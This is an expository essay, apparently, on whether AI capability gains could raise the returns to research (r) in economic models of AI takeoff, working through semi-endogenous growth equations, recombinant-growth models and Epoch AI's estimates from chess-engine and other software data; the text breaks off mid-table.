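# Whether AI capability gains can raise the returns to research in models of AI takeoff

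## What the returns parameter measures and what it would mean for it to rise

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with part of human work to far surpassing people, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Models of takeoff centre on a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, and the improved systems do more of that research or do it better, which improves the next systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its outcome an "intelligence explosion" (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Parts of the loop already operate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

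Better AI systems do more research, which produces better systems, but this loop need not accelerate. Each improvement uses up an idea that nobody can find again, and the easy ideas tend to go first. Modellers summarise the balance between these effects in one number, the returns to research effort (r), which is how many times AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is above 1, a loop that runs on software alone speeds up, causing a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, the loop slows down. Software gets most of the attention because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

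Most takeoff models treat r as a constant or let it decline. Two common reasons for thinking it could rise are that an advance in AI may open up research that was not possible before, and that more capable AI systems may be better researchers. To see whether either would raise r, we need to break it into its components.

### The standard law of motion

The equation behind most of these models comes from economics. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the growth models of the time made a prediction that the record of industrialised economies contradicted: more research effort should have brought faster growth. Jones's modified version is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find, so that steady progress needs ever more research effort. In the notation now common in work on AI it reads:

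(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the software level, a single number for how good AI algorithms, data and training methods are. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A. E is the research effort at a given moment, measured in researchers or their equivalent. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed of research.

The diminishing-returns exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as software improves. With β = 1 and a research team of constant size, software's growth rate halves each time software doubles. The parallel-work exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress becomes when more research goes on at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Economists often write the same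 law with φ (phi) in place of 1 − β.

The formula for r follows from asking what steady growth requires. Suppose that research effort and software both grow at constant rates. The growth rate of software can stay constant only if A^(−β) · E^λ stays constant, which means that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. In steady growth, cumulative research input rises at the same rate as current effort, so each doubling of it comes with λ/β doublings of software:

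r = λ/β

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes r as the ratio of output growth to input growth in a steady state. When λ = 1, the result does not depend on steady growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates the law over time and finds that A^β rises linearly with cumulative research. Once cumulative research is large compared with software's starting level, doubling it doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times.

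### Putting AI in place of the researchers

Up to this point E comes from outside the equation: somebody hires researchers. The loop closes when AI does all the research. On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how much computing each one needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, E = c·A, where c stands for the hardware. Substituting this into the law gives:

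(dA/dt)/A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. The research organisation Epoch AI states this condition in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* but cautions that research also involves experiments. If better software does not much reduce the computing power that experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration.

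When λ = 1, a small difference in β can determine whether software growth speeds up or slows down. If β = 0.8, then r = 1.25, and each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. Each doubling therefore takes 87% as long as the one before, and after ten doublings software grows four times as fast as at the start. If β = 1.25, then r = 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.25), a decrease of about 16%. After ten doublings, the growth rate is less than a fifth of its original value.

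Taken literally, the accelerating case has infinitely many doublings occurring in less than eight times the time the first one takes. Ord reads such singularities as features of the model, which will stop matching reality before it reaches them. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. The claim that r could rise therefore concerns only the stretch between today's systems and those limits, and nobody knows how long that stretch is.

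### Faster research and higher returns are different things

Suppose a new generation of AI tools makes every research project three times as fast. In the equation, this triples θ and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the returns to research don't rise, although it may look as if they do. Growth is three times as fast at every software level. With β = 1.25, growth still falls by 16% with each doubling of the software level, and after a little more than six doublings it is back at the rate it had before the tools arrived. With β = 0.8, growth would have accelerated without the tools, but they make the acceleration happen sooner.

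Economists separate level effects from growth effects in the same way. Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that improving researchers probably could not replace adding more of them as a source of lasting growth. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive than an unschooled one by a fixed amount, which raises the level of research effort only once.

Level effects can still be very large for a long time. In Jones's accounting, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and population growth, the only lasting source of growth in the model, supplied about 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can continue indefinitely. A few years of unusually fast AI progress are therefore weak evidence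 that r has risen, since a series of one-time gains would look much the same.

A level effect becomes a change of exponent if it repeats as software improves. If each doubling of software made research another 10% more productive, the gains would compound as A^0.14, and the exponent on A would rise by 0.14. That would be enough to turn a slight slowdown into a slight acceleration. An argument for rising returns therefore has to show that the gains would keep coming.

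### Four ways capability could matter

Software can improve in two ways. An efficiency gain lets a system do the same tasks equally well with less computing power. A capability gain lets it do tasks that earlier systems did less well or could not do at all. The assumption E = c·A fits efficiency gains, since halving the computing power each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same hardware. For capability gains, Chan and colleagues call the same assumption "potentially questionable". Ord goes further and describes the standard model as one of a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Capability could enter the model at four points.

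A discovery may make further discoveries possible. The adjacent possible is the set of discoveries one step away from what is already known, and a capability gain may enlarge it. In one current training method, models generate their own attempts at problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. A model too weak to succeed at all would learn nothing this way, so researchers could not pursue this line of research until models improved. If capability gains open new lines of research more and more often as software improves, β falls. A drop from 1.25 to 1 would raise r from 0.8 to the threshold.

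More capable researchers may also divide work better. Human teams duplicate experiments and struggle to split a hard problem into parts that people can work on in parallel. AI systems that plan and share results well might waste less effort, which would raise λ. But λ has less room to rise than β, because Tadepalli and Ord both take 1 as its upper limit. If λ were 0.8 today, even perfect coordination would only multiply r by 1.25.

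A third possibility concerns how much research labour a better system supplies. Tadepalli writes this relation as E = c·A^η, where the conversion exponent η (eta) is the number of times effective research labour, E, doubles when software, A, doubles once. The simplest models set η to one. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λη−β). The acceleration exponent, λη − β, is the number of times this growth rate doubles each time software doubles, so progress accelerates when it is positive.

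The argument for an η above one is that having more researchers cannot always make up for having less talented ones. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about one genius and a crowd of mediocre researchers, and conclude that capability gains might add more research labour than the proportional assumption allows. This could be enough to make growth accelerate. With λ = 1, β = 1.25 and η = 1.5, the acceleration exponent is +0.25, and growth becomes 19% faster with each doubling even though r is still 0.8. But nobody has measured η for capability gains, and it could just as well be below one if a doubling on the usual scales of software progress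 brings only a modest improvement in research skill.

The last route is for AI to take over more research tasks. While people still do some of the work, their part limits overall progress, however cheap and plentiful AI labour becomes. A capability gain that moves a task from people to AI removes some of this limit. Tadepalli models this as a separate channel and defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. In that model, doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, which differs from common usage.

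Of these four, only changes in β and λ alter r. A higher η lowers the r required for an explosion from 1 to 1/η, and the takeover of tasks by AI determines how closely research effort follows software before AI does everything. If β were falling, software would improve more per unit of effort even if humans did all the research. A high η would show only when AI systems do the research, so the record of human research provides little evidence about it.

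A claim that r has risen is meaningful only if the software level, A, is measured the same way throughout. Tadepalli notes that A has no natural scale. A researcher may measure it by the computing power needed to train a system of given ability, by the computing power needed to run one, or by something else. If A is redefined so that each old doubling counts as two, β halves and r doubles, even though research itself has not changed. The conversion exponent η also halves, so the product of η and r stays the same, and so does the conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

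### Why β already includes new discoveries

AI research has been opening new areas all along, so its continuing to do so doesn't show that estimates of r are too low. In the survey chapter *Growth and Ideas*, Jones explains that the exponent on existing knowledge is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They also leave fewer discoveries to make, just as each fish caught from a pond of 100 makes the next one harder to catch.

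AI research has many examples of fishing out. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. Both brought real gains that can't be repeated. But other methods became worth trying only because earlier ones had worked.

If the exhaustion of easy ideas alone would add 1.5 to β, and the opening of new ones subtracts 0.5, then β = 1. If the two effects were 3 and 2 instead, β would still be 1. We could not distinguish these cases using data on research inputs and software progress, because we can estimate only the difference between the two effects from such data. The estimate of β therefore already includes whatever the adjacent possible added in the past, so adding it again would double-count it.

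β falls only if new ideas open up faster, relative to the exhaustion of old ones, than they did over the years from which the estimate comes. Growth in the number of new openings as software improves is not enough, because the power law also allows for that, since the opening effect in this example gets stronger with every doubling. β could fall if, for instance, systems above some level of ability make whole classes of experiment feasible for the first time. It could also rise, if the best openings are already behind us. Treating β as constant means assuming that neither happens.

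### When β reaches zero

If capability pushed β far down, r would become a poor guide to how explosive progress is. Because β is in its denominator, r rises without limit as β falls towards zero, is undefined at zero, and is negative below zero, where progress is most explosive. The acceleration exponent has no such break. The table gives both measures for λ = 1 and η = 1, and compares a loop in which AI does all the research with one in which a human staff of constant size does it.

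| β | r | Acceleration exponent | Growth rate after one doubling, AI researchers | Growth rate after one doubling, constant human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 16% slower | 58% slower |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | unchanged | 50% slower |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 15% faster | 43% slower |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 41% faster | 29% slower |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 87% faster | 7% slower |
| 0 | undefined | 1 | 100% faster | unchanged |
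| −0.2 | −5 | 1.2 | 130% faster | 15% faster |

In the last column, a constant number of human researchers produces constant exponential growth when β = 0, as Paul Romer assumed in 1990. When β is below zero, the same number of researchers produces runaway growth without help from AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that, in its model, a software explosion requires β below zero if research labour cannot readily replace the computing power used in experiments, and that human researchers alone could produce an explosion under that condition on β. The paper also writes the condition for an explosion as a sum instead of a ratio, which avoids the problem with r.

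If a strong version of the argument were true, its effects should already be visible. Anyone who thinks β has long been negative, because each discovery opens up so many others, needs to explain why research teams of constant size have not made ever faster progress. A modest version, in which β falls from slightly above 1 to slightly below it, does not face this objection. That fall would still change the outcome, because published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, with wide margins of error around the threshold.

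### What economists have found outside AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on β. It compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Nearly everywhere, effort had risen steeply while results per researcher fell. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold. Jones observes in the 2021 paper that if β had been zero, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too.

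β varies widely. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, and 0.2 for chips. With λ = 1, these figures correspond to an r of about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips. Despite the low β for chips, results per researcher fell faster there than in the economy as a whole because the industry expanded its research so quickly. For cotton, one measure gives a β of −0.9, the only negative value they report, and another gives 2.5.

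Bloom and colleagues also considered the possibility that each field runs out of ideas while growth continues through new ones, as it did from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If new fields kept up the overall supply of ideas, results per researcher would hold steady across the economy. Instead, they fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early 2000s. New fields kept opening throughout that period, and the net figure stayed firmly positive. This is probably the best historical evidence against expecting the adjacent possible to keep returns up, although it comes from an economy in which people did the research.

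The same data offer slight evidence that β can change within a field. In two areas of cancer research, results per researcher rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. Bloom and colleagues take this to mean that, at least in some areas, ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. A young field could therefore show rising returns for a decade, but it is an open question whether AI research is still young in this sense.

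Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual reading in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Using records on all American firms with employees, they found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. They argue that growth fell short for other reasons, possibly including weaker spillovers of ideas between firms. For the feedback loop in AI, the number of patents matters less than proportional improvement, which A measures, and returns did fall on that measure. But if part of the decline comes from market structure or regulation, a β estimated from the wider economy may be too pessimistic for a laboratory that improves its own software. Fort and colleagues also object that economists can always make the law of motion fit the data by choosing a new β for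 each period and sector. The formula has a single, constant β, and it does not explain why β would be 0.2 in one field and 7 in another.

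## Growth models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones

The standard law of motion takes β as given. Economists use models of recombinant growth, in which people make new ideas by combining existing ones, to try to explain what determines it. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. If progress kept pace with the number of combinations, research would have rising returns, with β well below zero, and a constant number of researchers would produce runaway growth. Two obstacles are that most combinations are worthless and that somebody has to find the good ones. The models differ mainly in how they treat these obstacles.

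### The adjacent possible and the TAP equation

The theory of the adjacent possible comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who applies it to physical things as well as discoveries. Nobody could have built the Space Shuttle before there were rockets, for example. Kauffman and several co-authors turned this theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into an equation. In the simplest version that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, analyse, it reads:

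M_next = M + α · (2^M − M − 1)

M is the number of existing items, such as tools, molecules or ideas, and M_next is the number one step later. The bracket is the number of possible combinations of two or more items. Including or leaving out each item gives 2^M combinations, from which the formula subtracts the M single items and the empty set. α is the fraction of combinations that produce a new item in each step.

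Suppose every combination works (α = 1) and there are two items at the start. They form one combination, which brings the total to three. Three items form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, which brings the total to 127, and the fourth step brings it to about 10^38.

With α = 0.01 and the same two items, the explosion in Cortês and colleagues' calculation comes after 85 steps. The third item takes about 50 steps to appear, and the fourth about 15 more. The waits get shorter because a new item can join every combination that was already possible, which at least doubles the number of combinations. Each wait is therefore at most about half as long as the one before, so the total wait is finite, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*,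 proved that the explosion also happens when combinations succeed at random. In their example, which starts with ten items, each further ingredient makes a combination a hundred times less likely to succeed, but the number of items still becomes infinite after about 242 units of time on average.

Making combination harder only delays the explosion. Cortês and colleagues find that a system starting with two items explodes after 18 steps if each further ingredient makes success ten times less likely, and after 1,392 steps if each makes it a thousand times less likely. If items can also disappear, the system either dies out or explodes. In ten simulations by Steel and colleagues, it died out in three and exploded in seven. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related work in which the ageing of old items prevents the explosion in some cases.

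If M replaced the software level in the law of motion, β would be about −6 at ten items and about −13 at twenty. The figures are this extreme because the equation leaves out both obstacles. M counts items regardless of their value, and the equation includes no researchers to test combinations. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors could limit growth but leave this for future work.

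The evidence for the equation is mostly a resemblance between curves. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) describes it as a rough fit to the growing complexity of molecules since the universe began, of living species and of human tools. Steel and colleagues compare it with world economic output, which grew very slowly for most of the past 2,000 years and rose steeply from about 1850. They do not fit the equation to the data, and they mention a rival explanation, in which outside factors (mass production, international transport and computing) raised the rate of innovation. The resemblance is weak support because many processes produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

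### Weitzman: more combinations than anyone can test

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which researchers test every pair of ideas and 1% of pairs yield a useful new one. An initial 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Continuing this way gives about 600 ideas after four rounds, 1,900 after five and 19,000 after six, but the sixth round requires about 1.7 million tests.

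Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that the cost of this testing sets the pace of growth. In the long run, growth depends less on people's ability to generate ideas than on their ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates the mechanism as an equation:

new ideas per period = H · π(J/H)

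H is the number of new combinations available, J is the amount of resources for testing them, and π is the probability that a combination yields a useful idea. This probability rises with the resources spent on each combination, but with diminishing returns.

A simple function with these properties is π = J/(J + H). If J = 100, researchers find 50 ideas from 100 new combinations, 99 from 10,000, and just under 100 from a million. Once combinations are this plentiful, adding more makes almost no difference, but doubling J almost doubles the number of discoveries.

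Once possible combinations are plentiful, each unit of resources produces a fixed number of ideas. If the stock of ideas stands for the software level, λ = 1 and β = 1, because the same number of new ideas is a smaller proportion of a larger stock. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore 1. While combinations are still scarce, new ideas make further ideas easier to find, so β is below 1 and r is above 1. So in Weitzman's model, r falls towards 1 as the number of possible combinations grows.

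Without the limit on testing, growth would be faster than exponential, which Tsur and Zemel (2006) consider unrealistic in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. With the limit, and with a fixed share of output going to research, Weitzman obtains steady exponential growth. In Tsur and Zemel's version, however, a planner chooses how much to spend on research, and growth can stop. Privileggi describes how an economy with too little capital for its level of knowledge eventually stops investing in research and stagnates, although many combinations remain untested.

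In the steady case, an AI feedback loop with η = 1 has an acceleration exponent of zero, so the pace of progress is constant. Progress accelerates only if testing capacity grows faster than software. AI might also reduce the number of tests by predicting which combinations are promising. *Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) finds that such predictions can either raise or lower the demand for testing.

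### Jones: how good is the best combination?

All useful ideas are equally valuable in Weitzman's model, but Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, assumes that ideas vary in quality and that people use only the best one. Jones recalls that when Paul Romer presented calculations of the enormous number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of them were bad ones, like chicken ice cream.

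Suppose there are n ingredients. A recipe includes or leaves out each one, so there are 2^n recipes. The quality of each recipe is a random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the share of recipes above a given quality shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time that quality rises by 1. The quality of the best of K recipes then grows in line with ln K, the natural logarithm of K.

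Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and ln 1,024 is about 6.9. Twenty ingredients make 1,048,576 recipes, and the logarithm is about 13.9. Going from ten to twenty ingredients gives about a thousand times as many recipes, but the best one is only about twice as good. Each additional ingredient doubles the number of recipes and improves the best one by the same amount, about 0.69.

Combination therefore offsets the scarcity of good recipes without raising returns. If each researcher added a fixed number of recipes, each further improvement of 0.69 would take twice as much research as the last, and β would keep rising. If each researcher instead adds a fixed number of ingredients, each improvement takes the same amount of research, so β is 1, as in Weitzman's model, and r is 1 if λ = 1. Jones's full model also allows ingredients to become easier or harder to add as their number grows. It does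 this with the same kind of equation as the 1995 model, so part of β remains an assumption.

The result depends on how rare excellent recipes are. Jones derives how fast the best recipe improves under several distributions of recipe quality. The values of β and r in the table follow from those results, assuming that each unit of research adds a fixed number of new ingredients and that λ = 1.

| Distribution of recipe quality | The best of 2^n recipes grows in line with | β | r |
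|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (excellent recipes extremely rare) | ln n | rises without limit | falls towards 0 |
| Normal | √n | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | n | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal | an exponential function of √n | falls towards 0 | rises without limit |
| Pareto (excellent recipes fairly common) | an exponential function of n | 0 | undefined |

Returns rise in the lognormal case, where the logarithm of quality is normally distributed. This assumption is plausible if new methods multiply performance instead of adding to it, so theory alone cannot rule out rising returns.

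Jones uses patent data to judge which distributions of idea quality are realistic. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, a typical new idea is a large proportional improvement, and a constant flow of new ideas is enough for steady growth. If the distribution has a thinner tail, such as an exponential one, excellent ideas are rarer, improvements become proportionally smaller, and steady growth requires an exponentially rising flow. American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which suggested a constant flow, but they received 186,000 in 2019. An index of breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, rose more than 20-fold over the century. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, which relies on Pareto tails, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, but growth did not rise by nearly that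 much. Jones concludes that the evidence fits thinner tails better, although changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare over time.

Jones's model also has a testing problem. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 new recipes to evaluate, and the twenty-first adds over a million. If researchers had to test every one, Weitzman's limit would apply again. Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and compares researchers with chess grandmasters, who often find the best move among an enormous number of possible continuations. Even then, researchers must become able to dismiss twice as many recipes with each new ingredient just to keep β at 1. Gains in AI researchers' capabilities might therefore have to stop returns from falling before they could raise them.

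### Agrawal, McHale and Oettl: AI that improves the search

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) presents a four-step model in which the ability to find good combinations is a parameter that AI could change.

First, researchers can draw on only part of what is known. If there are A ideas, each researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ, the access exponent, is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher has access to 10 ideas out of 100, or 20 out of 400. Economists call this fall in the accessible share, from 10% to 5% as knowledge grows, the burden of knowledge. Access includes ideas a researcher could look up when needed, so better search tools could raise φ.

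Second, the accessible ideas form 2^(A^φ) combinations. This gives 1,024 combinations when A is 100 and over a million when A is 400.

The third step turns combinations into discoveries and depends on a search exponent, s, between 0 and 1. When there are many combinations, a 1% increase in their number raises discoveries by about s%. The value of s depends on how many valuable combinations exist and how good researchers are at finding them.

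Finally, the model allows for duplicated work through the parallel-work exponent, λ. In the notation of the standard law, the result is:

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · (2^(s·A^φ) − 1)/s

As s approaches zero, the last factor approaches ln 2 · A^φ. This is the logarithm of the number of combinations, as in Jones's exponential case. Dividing by A then gives the standard law of motion:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · ln 2 · E^λ · A^(−(1−φ))

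The diminishing-returns exponent, β, is therefore 1 − φ, and r = λ/(1 − φ). Agrawal and colleagues interpret this limiting case as local search. A researcher starts from a combination known to work and changes one ingredient at a time, so the number of variations to try grows only in proportion to the number of ideas. A positive s means researchers can search a larger fraction of all possible combinations. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that deep learning could raise s, especially in fields where ingredients interact in complicated ways. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose AI predicts which molecules might make effective drugs.

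AI could change the returns to research by changing φ or s. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4 and, with λ = 1, raises r from 2 to 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues expect search tools such as Google and BenchSci, which helps scientists find compounds for experiments, to raise φ and permanently increase growth. But a tool that doubled the number of ideas each researcher could find would double A^φ and leave φ unchanged. In the limiting case, this would raise the level of A but not its long-run growth rate. A tool raises φ only if the factor by which it multiplies the ideas a researcher can find increases as the literature grows.

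The effect of s depends on how s changes as knowledge grows. The table shows the growth rate of knowledge per period for φ = 0.5 and constant research effort, with θ · E^λ set to 1.

| Ideas known (A) | Ideas accessible to a researcher | Growth with s = 0 | Growth with s fixed at 0.1 | Growth with s = 1/√A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 1.7% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
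| 6,400 | 80 | 0.9% | 40% | 1.25% |

If s stays at 0.1, growth first slows and then accelerates without limit, even with a constant number of researchers. Agrawal and colleagues show that growth eventually accelerates this way for any fixed positive s. In the last column, s starts at 0.1 but halves each time the number of accessible ideas doubles. Growth is 44% faster than with s = 0 at every level of knowledge, but it declines just as quickly. β is the same in both columns, so the better search method has only a level effect.

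Agrawal and colleagues assume that s shrinks to zero as knowledge grows, because the search eventually becomes too complex for any method. They conclude that the standard law holds again in the long run and that a one-time improvement in s speeds up growth only temporarily. This conclusion also requires s · A^φ to shrink to zero. If s shrinks more slowly than A^φ grows, the number of discoveries can still explode. In a middle case, s · A^φ increases by 0.1 each time knowledge doubles, and β ends up 0.1 lower, which is a permanent but limited rise in returns.

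The paper contains no measurements of s. It makes the assumption partly because ever-rising growth rates would lead to the breakdown of "any reasonable growth model". The model therefore describes how AI could raise returns but provides no evidence on whether it will.

The restriction on φ also limits how well the model applies to actual research. If φ is between 0 and 1, β is too, so r is above 1 whenever λ = 1, even without better search. But Bloom and colleagues' published estimate of β for the American economy is about 3.1, which would require a φ of about −2.1. The model seems to leave out much of the difficulty that comes from easy ideas running out, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of AI's effects than their size.

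An extension of the model covers research teams, whose members pool their knowledge. When s is close to zero, merging two teams doesn't change the total number of discoveries. With s = 0.1, two separate teams with 10 ideas each make 20 discoveries between them, while one team with all 20 ideas makes 30. Better coordination and better search therefore reinforce each other. Pooling knowledge could help AI systems, which can share results quickly, but the gain depends on team members knowing different things. A thousand copies of one AI system add little to each other's knowledge unless they learn from different experiments.

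### Which assumptions make returns rise

In all the models that include researchers, returns to research depend on how quickly the ability to find good combinations grows compared with how quickly good combinations become rare. Even with an enormous number of possible combinations, returns can rise, stay level or fall. They rise if s shrinks slowly enough as knowledge grows, if AI tools keep raising φ, or if the quality of new ideas follows a distribution such as the lognormal. They stay level if quality follows a thinner-tailed distribution, such as the exponential or the normal, and researchers can sort through the growing number of combinations. They fall if researchers cannot do so, or if excellent ideas are as rare as in the Gompertz case.

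The record of the past century counts against the explosive versions. Jones cites a study of American patents in which the share that combined existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the 19th century to more than 75% in recent decades. The stock of technologies to combine has also grown enormously. Yet productivity growth in the United States slowed from 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014, with a partial recovery around 2000, according to figures that Agrawal and colleagues take from the economist Robert Gordon. This happened even though research effort rose steeply over the same period.

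Longer histories look more favourable, because growth accelerated over the past 2,000 years. But the number of people who could have ideas also grew, and in the standard law of motion, growth can accelerate when research effort rises fast enough, even if β is positive. Steel and colleagues point out that output per person follows a similar curve to total output. This does not rule out population growth as the explanation, since a larger population that produces more ideas can also raise output per person.

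A defender of the TAP equation could reply that steady growth in the past doesn't rule out a later explosion. Cortês and colleagues study a variant in which most new items are modifications of single existing items. The number of items grows by a steady 1% per step until combinations suddenly dominate at around step 210. But growth in this variant's steady phase needs no increase in effort, whereas the modern economy has needed far more researchers just to keep growing.

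Agrawal and colleagues' model with a fixed s is harder to dismiss, because it combines diminishing returns at first with explosive growth later. In the example with s = 0.1, β is already 0.31 when 100 ideas are known, compared with 0.5 in the limiting case. It falls to 0.08 at 400 ideas and is negative at 1,600. Estimates of β from successive periods of AI research could in principle reveal such a decline while growth was still slowing, and so give warning of the explosive growth.

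## Epoch AI's estimates of returns and its GATE model

Researchers could detect a decline in β only if they could measure β well. Many of the estimates that takeoff modellers use for software come from Epoch AI. Most of these estimates put r above 1, but the best data give a value slightly below 1.

### Two ways to estimate r

The quickest method uses the steady-growth formula, dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

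Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. When the growth of research effort changes, software can take years to reach its new steady growth rate, and until then the ratio is misleading.

Their fuller methods use the law of motion. Solving it shows that the increase in A^β between any two dates should be proportional to the research effort at each moment raised to the power λ, summed over that period. Researchers can then use maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of β and λ that make the observed record most probable, allowing for random variation. Because the law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), estimating them takes at least four measurements of the software level, and in practice many more.

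Even plentiful data may not separate the exponents. If research effort and software both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of the exponents, so a fall in β would look the same as a rise in λ. In the American data, the correlation between the number of researchers and productivity is 0.974, so the 67 annual figures contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues obtain an r of about 0.25 from these data, but they cannot rule out that λ is zero, in which case the number of researchers made no difference to productivity growth. This weakens Bloom and colleagues' argument that ideas are getting harder to find, because it assumes that the researchers they counted were driving the growth.

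### Computer chess

The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 using Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as one doubling of software efficiency, because doubling computing speed would raise the rating by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out changes to the program.

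Epoch AI used 255 measurements of efficiency to estimate that β is 0.48 and λ is 0.39. This gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are quite possible.

The naive method would have estimated returns of 2.4, the ratio of 55% annual growth in efficiency to 23% annual growth in testing. But with the fitted exponents, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. On this reading, Stockfish was improving at an unsustainable pace, and the naive method overstates returns because it treats that pace as sustainable.

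Unlike the American data, the chess data also provide some evidence that research effort affects progress. Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one in which testing affects progress and one in which it does not, and compared how well they predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with testing as under the one without. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because volunteers may run more tests when they expect progress, and the analysis does not correct for this.

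In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The statistical model treats the jump as a rare stroke of luck and uses the same β before and after it. If the neural network made a new series of improvements possible, as the theory of the adjacent possible suggests it could, the estimate would blend an earlier β with a later, lower one.

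### Four fields with less data

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years. These fields included reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once; and linear programming, a technique for problems such as scheduling. The researchers measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject. Maximum likelihood estimation needs more data than this, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it using the evidence.

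| Field | Period | Time for software efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
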